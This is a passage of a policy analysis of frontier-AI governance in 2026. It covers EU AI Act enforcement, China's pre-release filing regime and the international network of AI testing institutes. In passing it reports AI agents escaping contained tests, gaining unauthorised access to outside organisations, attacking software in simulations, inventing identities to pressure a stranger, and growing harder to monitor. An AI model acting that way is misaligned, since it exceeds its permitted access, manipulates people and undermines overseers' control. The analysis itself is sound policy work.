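The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in details that Article 55 leaves out, such as how much testing is enough and how many days a company has to report an incident. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the third, a company promises to write a framework for managing systemic risk, to give the Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale, and to report a serious cyber-security breach within five days.

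Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first signatories, in 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

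Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can point to the Code as its way of complying. *Article 55* requires a provider that has not signed either to follow an official European standard or to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not guarantee compliance, because a company can sign the Code and then break it.

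Meta's refusal to sign the Code mattered less in 2025, when its models were behind the frontier. If Meta still hasn't signed, the Office's experts have to assess Muse Wonder from whatever evidence Meta chooses to offer, which will take them more time.

### From a letter to a fine

The mildest power is the request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

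If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the EU's member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to reach a model, or by other means, "including source code". It can also hire independent experts to do the testing. The detailed rules for evaluations date only from 20 July 2026, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

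Article 93 lets the Commission "request" changes from a provider, but a provider that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These steps must be "necessary and appropriate", but the article doesn't explicitly require an evaluation first. A provider may instead offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make legally binding.

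The last enforcement step is a fine, which Article 101 of the AI Act caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, hear its reply and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

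For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is:

€40 billion × 3% = €1.2 billion

This is over a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation, but it is only about 11 days of the provider's revenue. Suppose that the provider could launch a model 30 days early by skipping some safety work, and that this would raise its revenue by a fifth during those days:

€40 billion ÷ 365 × 30 × 20% ≈ €660 million

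A provider certain to pay the maximum fine would lose money by launching early. But if it thought it had a one-in-three chance of paying, the expected fine would be €400 million, and the early launch would look profitable. Some of the €660 million would go on serving customers, but the real gain could still be larger because a lead over rivals may last much longer than 30 days.

Fast growth weakens the fine further. If the provider's revenue has tripled since the year on which the Commission bases the fine, the early launch brings in almost €2 billion, so the provider comes out ahead even if it is certain to be fined €1.2 billion. A slow case would partly correct this if the Commission bases the fine on revenue in the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases.

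Losing access to the European market could cost much more than a fine. If the same provider earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, two months off the market would cost it about €1.3 billion, and some customers would switch to a rival permanently. The loss would keep growing until the provider fixed the problem, whereas a company can pay a fine and carry on. Market access is therefore the EU's best source of leverage over a foreign developer, although European businesses would lose the model too.

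### What the Office has done since August

The Commission has publicly used only the first of these powers. By 6 December 2026, it had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no demand for changes under Article 93 and no fine.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Spanish website TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the letters went to more than thirty recipients and that there were two sets of questions, one on safety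 and security and the other on copyright and transparency.

The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The most serious cases are OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in and an incident the same summer in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI appears to have notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to the web address of a Euractiv story linked from *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

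The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission didn't recall any, but in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

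In November, the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. On the record, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

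There is little public information about the EU's access to the newest American models. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before the enforcement powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber-security agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The EU got access to Mythos only in June, after waiting months (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

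Both companies therefore gave access to their models before the Commission could compel them to, but they knew it would soon have that power. Regnier had said publicly that the Commission would secure access to Mythos after August if it needed to. There is no public sign that the Office has tested GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's latest models.

No developer is known to have delayed or changed a model because the Office told it to. The companies may have changed their security practices after the October letters, but they were also under pressure from lawsuits, customers and the American government.

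### Whether the Act covers an escaped test

The companies have a plausible legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that aren't yet on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

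According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the Commission would probably answer that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports that argument because it covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's case would be stronger if the models involved were already on sale in Europe, since the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market.

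The timing of the hacks may also be a problem. When they happened, the companies' duties already applied, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August. The companies could argue that it can't punish them for what they did before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that their risk assessments were still inadequate in the autumn.

If the companies win this argument, the Office will have little power over models that developers use only in-house, where some of the worst incidents have started.

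### Staff and speed

According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission has set up an enforcement team of 38 people. That is very few to supervise more than thirty providers, and someone who can read a legal filing may not be able to tell whether a cybersecurity test used enough tokens.

The Office can partly make up for this. The Act makes developers pay for and run most of the tests, and Article 92 lets the Commission hire independent experts for the rest. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and set up ways for whistleblowers and companies that build products on the models to report problems.

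But the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, as The Future Society and other campaign groups point out in an open letter summarised by Uuk. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. This is the most convincing criticism of the Office. A developer might honestly report a low score because it gave its model too few tokens, and a small team could easily miss the mistake.

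The procedure is also slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and five months later the Commission was still deciding whether to open a case. In that time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and replaced it with GPT-6.2. Under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine, of €120 million.

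The Commission could move faster in an emergency, because it doesn't have to hold a structured dialogue and can have a model restricted without first finishing a case for a fine. Some delay is also worthwhile, because it lets a company facing a European fine see the case against it and respond. The American order against Fable took effect within hours but gave no reasons.

Even so, the Act is badly suited to a flaw found a week before launch, like the one in the pathogen example. The developer would have to assess the risk and, if it had signed the Code, normally send the Office a report by launch day, but the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply. By the time the Office had consulted the board and got access, the model would probably have been released. The Office could still have a closed model withdrawn, which would limit the damage, but it couldn't recall an open-weight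 one.

### Trade threats and products kept out of Europe

President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google, according to Stan. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response, and tariffs would hurt Europe's exporters. The AI Office has little protection from this pressure because it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade deals. The Commission therefore has to consider car exports when it decides whether to fine an American developer.

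The threats haven't stopped the Commission from questioning the two leading American developers by name and, it seems, preparing cases against both. But Washington has more reason to retaliate against a fine or a withdrawal than against a letter. If the Commission finds a serious breach and then settles for vague promises, trade pressure will be a likely explanation. Publishing the reasons for its decision would make such a retreat harder to hide.

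Developers can also keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images. It blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, although its main worry seems to have been data protection law. European companies then have to work with older tools, and their complaints put pressure on the Commission to relax the rules.

This threat is weaker from a company that depends on sales. The provider in the example above would give up about €22 million a day by staying out of the EU, and its rivals would gladly serve its customers. Meta could afford to wait because it gave Llama away. A short delay also need not harm safety if the developer uses it to finish tests it should have done anyway.

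The Commission has less leverage when developers withhold their most dangerous models. Anthropic sold Mythos only to a few chosen partners, so it had little European revenue to lose by making the EU wait. Meanwhile, European banks and hospitals went without a tool that could have found their security weaknesses. If a developer never offers a model in the EU, the Commission has no market access to take away, even though someone could still use that model to attack a European hospital.

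## China's control over model release

In China, a developer needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. The European Commission can withdraw a model after its launch, but neither the EU nor the United States has a standing approval system like China's.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and a company's internal use. Seven national authorities issued them jointly, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

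### How a chatbot gets approved

Filing began as paperwork. In 2022 the regulator started a registry of recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos people see. Companies had to report theirs within ten working days after launch, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Generative services, however, have to pass the filing process before launch.

A company must file a generative product's algorithm with the central regulator and the service itself with the provincial office, the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. It submits test results, either its own or those of an agency it has hired, and the authorities then run their own tests, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. A business that only builds on someone else's approved model registers with its local office instead.

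Consultants quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help companies with the filing, and one expected the official review to take about four months, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. ChinaTalk warns that the procedures are "poorly formalized and constantly changing" and that its sources contradicted each other. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the city's average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). For a large developer, the wait is probably a much bigger burden than the fee.

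The list of approved services grew from 64 entries in December 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. By the end of 2025 it had 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest count, for 31 October 2026, is 1,245 services, plus 955 applications registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice doesn't count refusals, so outsiders can't work out a pass rate from it. Many of the 1,245 are presumably minor products, since China has far fewer frontier developers than that.

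### What the tests look for

The best public guide to the grounds for refusal is a national standard, GB/T 45654, in force since 1 November 2025. It isn't legally binding, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the benchmark that large models have to meet in practice. An English translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), gives these thresholds (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University):

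| What the developer checks | How much | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | A sample, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |

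An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values" and include pornography, false information and inciting people to subvert state power. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

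A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model must be able to discuss these subjects in acceptable terms rather than avoid politics. Developers train their models to follow the official line to get through the filing, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. They also add keyword filters that make the user start a new conversation when a banned term appears. These filters help explain why the standard tolerates failures in up to 10% of answers, since that figure applies to the model's output before filtering.

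The 31 risks don't include helping with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon. The closest are endangering national security, promoting terrorism and a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. An official could stretch these to cover instructions for making a pathogen, but nothing in the list obliges a developer to test whether a model will provide them. To protect models from attackers, the standard does make developers look for backdoors in them and fix flaws in the software they build with, but these measures don't protect people from harm a model could cause.

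The scoring is also badly suited to rare but disastrous failures. Suppose that a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on terrorism, the minimum, and that a tester asks them all. A model that fails every one of the 50 and passes everything else scores:

1,950 ÷ 2,000 = 97.5%

It passes easily. An average like this is a reasonable way to keep a chatbot's political answers in line, because one bad answer in 40 does the state little damage. But a single working set of instructions for making a pathogen could do serious harm. A list of questions also can't measure what an agent does when it has 50 million tokens and a network to break into.

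Some state-linked researchers examine severe risks, but outside the filing process. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu (which makes GLM) and Alibaba's Qwen team. It rated two high risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). There is no public sign that the regulator acted on the result.

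### What 2025 and 2026 added

Most of the newer rules extend control over content and services. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules for chatbots that imitate people took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The bulletin also reports that the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a clean-up campaign. The EU's AI Office has no comparable enforcement record, though many of the 14,000 products were probably small apps.

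Other additions come closer to addressing severe risk. In September 2025, officials updated draft guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, and the next month, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law directed the state to strengthen its monitoring and assessment of AI risks. In 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued guidance on AI agents. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents, reports that the guidance leaves low-risk uses largely to self-assessment and that a mandatory safety standard for agents is planned.

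Until that standard arrives, Chinese rules have a large gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that they reach agents "not at all", and agents caused the most alarming incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. A general AI law might close the gap. The government put one on its legislative plan in 2023 but hadn't enacted it by October 2026.

### A safety association with no powers

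The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to AISI, has no part in approving models. It launched in February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. China had been left out of the network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way to claim a place in international discussions of AI.

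Unlike the British and American offices, the Chinese association is a coalition of existing institutions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that its Chinese name literally translates as "network". Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where many of its leading staff also work. Other members include CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It doesn't seem to have published its own budget or headcount, and it presumably relies on its members for money and staff.

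The association has plenty of expertise, but it can't demand access to a model, delay a launch or fine anyone. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) still calls the association's creation a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. That may prove right if the regulator starts taking the association's advice on severe risks. For now, the people in China who know most about dangerous capabilities mostly work outside the organisations that can stop a release.

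### A regulator's partners

The Chinese government also needs the companies it supervises. According to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, and the Chinese government has backed open models and rapid adoption across the economy. In July 2026 an official from the industry ministry listed more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of open-source AI models among the country's achievements in innovation, as Chen (2026) reported in *工信部：人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次*.

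Local governments treat approvals as a sign of economic success. In a press release titled *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government boasts that the city has 30% of the country's registered large models. An official whose city competes on the number of approvals has little reason to be strict about anything except politics.

The companies also help write the rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft GB/T 45654, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry. Their involvement suggests regulatory capture less than it would elsewhere, because they clearly didn't persuade the state to drop its political requirements. They may have had more influence over the other requirements. CSET's editor doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

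### After the weights are public

Much of this control depends on a company running the service. The provider filters what users type, suspends those who keep asking for banned content and updates its keyword list every week. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone in another country can run the model without these measures and try to train away its refusals.

In October 2026, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from China's commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, although the list was still a draft. The proposal would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson said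 in an interview carried by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure or obtained by non-state groups.

The proposed export controls address severe misuse far more directly than the 31 risks do, but open-weight models may largely escape them. The ministry plans near-automatic licences for companies that open-source their technology, and it exempts whatever is already public. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyber-attacks, were already available to download. Within a week of the notice, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and won the right to open-source and license their models abroad, according to a state-media account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state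 media says* (2026). A week is too short to test two developers' models thoroughly for dangerous abilities, unless the work had begun earlier.

The draft also has commercial aims. It would ban exports of large models trained on what the state classes as "core data". Months earlier, the commerce ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about how to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

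### Strong control, weak safety oversight

Analysts who think the system works tend to stress its reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that the system covers what models produce "more completely than any other regime" and also covers their training data. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it as preemptive because formal review comes before release.

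Others see these controls mainly as censorship. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* argues that the government's top priority is keeping control of information, and that providers have lighter pre-launch duties for other risks. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* says the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It adds that the body that writes them has become less transparent.

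The two camps are mostly describing different things, and both have a point. China has shown that a government can make every major developer in the country change its models before release, which no safety body in Britain, the United States or the EU has done. Companies competing for users seem very unlikely to build chatbots that break off conversations unless they are made to. But the second camp is right about what the state has used this power for. The regulator has access and authority, but its expertise in severe risks is unproven, and it is not independent of the government, which wants Chinese models to spread around the world. If its staff decided that an open-weight model was too dangerous to publish, they would have to argue against national policy, probably in private. The detailed public assessments of what Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do in a cyber-attack came from Britain, the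 United States and a rival company.

If the pathogen flaw turned up in a Chinese model a week before launch, the Cyberspace Administration could delay the launch indefinitely by not completing the filing. It would not have to meet a threshold like the one in Anthropic's draft bill. But it would first have to know about the flaw, and the developer's 2,000 questions may not include any about pathogens. If the model were an upgrade to one already approved, the standard would require only a new in-house assessment. And if the developer had already put the weights online, delaying the chatbot would stop almost no one except ordinary Chinese users from using the model.

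## International cooperation and Britain's loss of early access

The companies that build frontier models sell them across most of the world, while each safety body answers to its own government. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the successor to the network of safety institutes, tries to narrow that gap. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. In September 2026, news broke that the American government had asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

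### Comparing notes on tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can't give orders to developers or to its own members. It holds meetings, publishes advice and occasionally runs a joint test across several institutes. In July 2026 it met in Seoul with companies and civil society groups, alongside a large machine-learning conference. It had just finished its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests of language models.

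Much of the guidance is about making results comparable. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), it covers the settings evaluators use to generate a model's answers, the criteria for scoring them and the logs evaluators should keep. These details can change results substantially. AISI found that the best models could handle two-hour cyber tasks with one token budget and 14-hour tasks with another. Two institutes that hadn't agreed on a budget could report different figures for the same model, and its developer could quote whichever it preferred.

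Members also published papers on questions the guidance does not answer. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, including the tools around the model. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but would withhold details that could help attackers or spoil the test by ending up in a model's training data. France's institute advised institutes short of money to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

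In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise, a pilot test of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. In July 2025, members tested agents for fraud, cyber-security threats and leaks of sensitive information. Both exercises aimed mainly to improve the tests, so they put little pressure on any developer.

### Why "safety" left the name

When the network changed its name in December 2025, the UK government said the new name reflected "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind testing.

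Politics probably mattered more. Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, reports that members had already discussed a new name that July, after Britain and the United States renamed their own institutes. Some members opposed the change and the proposal failed. It passed five months later, too soon for the science of testing to have changed much.

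The new name may have been a reasonable concession to keep the United States, where most frontier developers are based, in the network. But NIST said in February 2026 that the American office would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

### Three ways to gain leverage

Cooperation could strengthen governments against developers by sharing costs and skills, by setting common standards, or by setting joint conditions for entering their markets.

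International cooperation has gone furthest in sharing costs and skills. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. AISI reports that in 2026 it also released more of its research tools, agreed to share findings with Australia's institute and issued a joint statement with Germany.

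The possible savings are large. Suppose that two engineers need three months to build one realistic, week-long cyber task. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for a technical employee, the task costs:

2 × ¼ × $350,000 = $175,000

If all ten members built the same 20 tasks separately, they would spend $35 million. Dividing up the list and sharing the results would reduce that to $3.5 million, saving about twice the American office's annual budget. The real saving would be smaller, because institutes can't safely share their most dangerous tests and some members couldn't build their part of the list.

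Common standards would stop a developer from escaping one country's rules by training or launching its models in another. The network hasn't produced any that bind developers. Its guidance is advisory and written for outside evaluators, so developers can ignore it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. But the United States is also in the G20, and its president thinks developers should largely police themselves.

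Nobody has tried joint conditions on market access. Several governments would have to agree to keep a model off their markets until it passed the same test. Take the provider from the EU example, which has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. If Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together brought in another fifth, the group could threaten:

€40 billion × 40% = €16 billion a year

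That is twice what the EU can threaten alone, and any developer would find it hard to give up. But Britain, for one, would need new legislation to take part. Each government would also be tempted to let its own businesses use the model while the others held out, and the US might respond with tariffs.

### The hold on new models

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI hadn't tested it, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office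 replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

Four weeks before the launch, AISI had publicly reported that Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a stranger, which raised the question of whether Anthropic was retaliating. The company gave no reason for its decision and didn't connect it to the July incident, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models in future, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

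Politico's report of 24 September made Washington the more likely explanation. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who had stopped CAISI's public reports in June. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

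A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, links the request to White House concern about the cyber-security risks of increasingly capable models.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is publicly known to have missed, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, may also have been affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to these launches, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so OpenAI was still giving AISI early access at the start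 of the month. The official's remark about a policy for every model could still be true if the Americans tested Astra first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher says the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). On 12 October Narayan said that AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). No published agreement appears to support that assurance, so the White House could make the same request again.

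The usual figure of 17 days runs from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 instead gives 40 days. But AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests until about 1 October, so for most of that time it couldn't have run all its usual tests on Mythos 5.1 anyway.

### A second gatekeeper

The American request had a sensible purpose. A model good at finding software flaws may find some in American government networks, and officials would want to fix them before anyone else could look. The versions AISI tests are also more dangerous than the public ones, because developers often switch off the classifiers. AISI had lost control of its own agents in July, although the official didn't give that as a reason.

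The argument is much weaker for models on general sale. If the hold covered Opus 5.5, a foreign spy could pay to use the model from 22 September, just after the US government had kept it from an ally's testers. AISI could pay for it too, but it would have lost the weeks before launch, when a warning is most useful.

Before September, AISI's main weakness seemed to be its dependence on developers. The hold showed that AISI also depends on the developers' home government. Anthropic may have been willing to share Mythos 5.1, but Commerce had switched off the company's previous models in June with a single letter, so Anthropic had good reason to treat a White House request as an order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

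This complicates the case for giving AISI a legal right to demand models. If Parliament passed such a law and the US Commerce Department then used export controls to forbid the transfer, the developer would have to break the law in one of the two countries. An American company with most of its staff and computers at home would presumably obey the US government. A British law would still help when a developer refuses for its own reasons, but it would do little when the White House blocks access. In that case Britain needs diplomacy, which worked this time.

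### Countries further back in the queue

Britain lost something that most countries never had. The Mythos models show how unequal access is even within the network:

| Tester | Basis for access | What happened with Mythos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Voluntary agreements with five developers, backed by a government that controls exports | Tested Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, before launch |
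| Britain | Voluntary arrangements with four developers | Tested Mythos Preview, but not Mythos 5.1 before its release |
| European Union | Legal power to demand access since August 2026 | Waited months and got access in June |
| Australia | None reported | Had no chance to test it |

Pearls and Irritations attributes Australia's exclusion to money, arguing that Britain's institute gets early access because it has 16 times as much funding as Australia's. This explanation has some merit, because a developer gains useful advice from a skilled tester but not from one that is still hiring, as Australia's institute was. The article itself expresses doubt that the Australian institute could have contributed much.

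But money can't fully explain which governments get early access. The EU is a far larger market than Britain and had an AI Office with more than 140 planned staff, yet it waited months for Mythos. Britain had the advantage of starting early, but still lost early access in September. The A$100 million a year that the article asks for would fund an Australian team worth cooperating with, but it wouldn't guarantee the team any models to test.

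Australia can't rely on Britain to fill the gap either. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models as well as research, but AISI's summary of its 2026 agreement with Australia mentions only best practices and research findings. Developers presumably give AISI their unreleased models in confidence, so it may not be free to warn Australia about what it finds.

Smaller institutes can still do useful work without anyone's permission. They can download and test open-weight models. They can also follow Singapore's advice and test finished products, such as a bank's chatbot in the languages its customers speak, which AISI is unlikely to do. This would protect their citizens from many ordinary failures, but the institutes would learn about a dangerous new model at about the same time as criminals.

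### Whose models get examined

The AI Security Institute's list of its work shows two joint British and American assessments of named American models in late 2024 and none since. The list also shows a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, from July 2026, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

This work was useful but politically easy. Neither government risked its relationship with a domestic developer, and the finding made American companies look good. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, had no obligation to change anything, and there is no public sign that it changed anything.

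The publicly known joint tests therefore mostly cover foreign companies' models. The British and American offices may still privately share findings about American models, which would be more useful than another report on a Chinese one.

Testing by a single foreign government has done more. AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects in simulations, while the American office has published no assessment of Astra. A British tester has less reason to protect an American company's reputation, and the White House can't order it to stay silent. But the British tester has no authority over the company, and the White House can ask the company to withhold its next model from foreign testers. American officials have that authority, but they also have their own reasons not to embarrass an American company.

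### A channel between Washington and Beijing

China doesn't belong to the network, so any cooperation between China and the United States, which have the strongest developers, has to happen outside it. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents.

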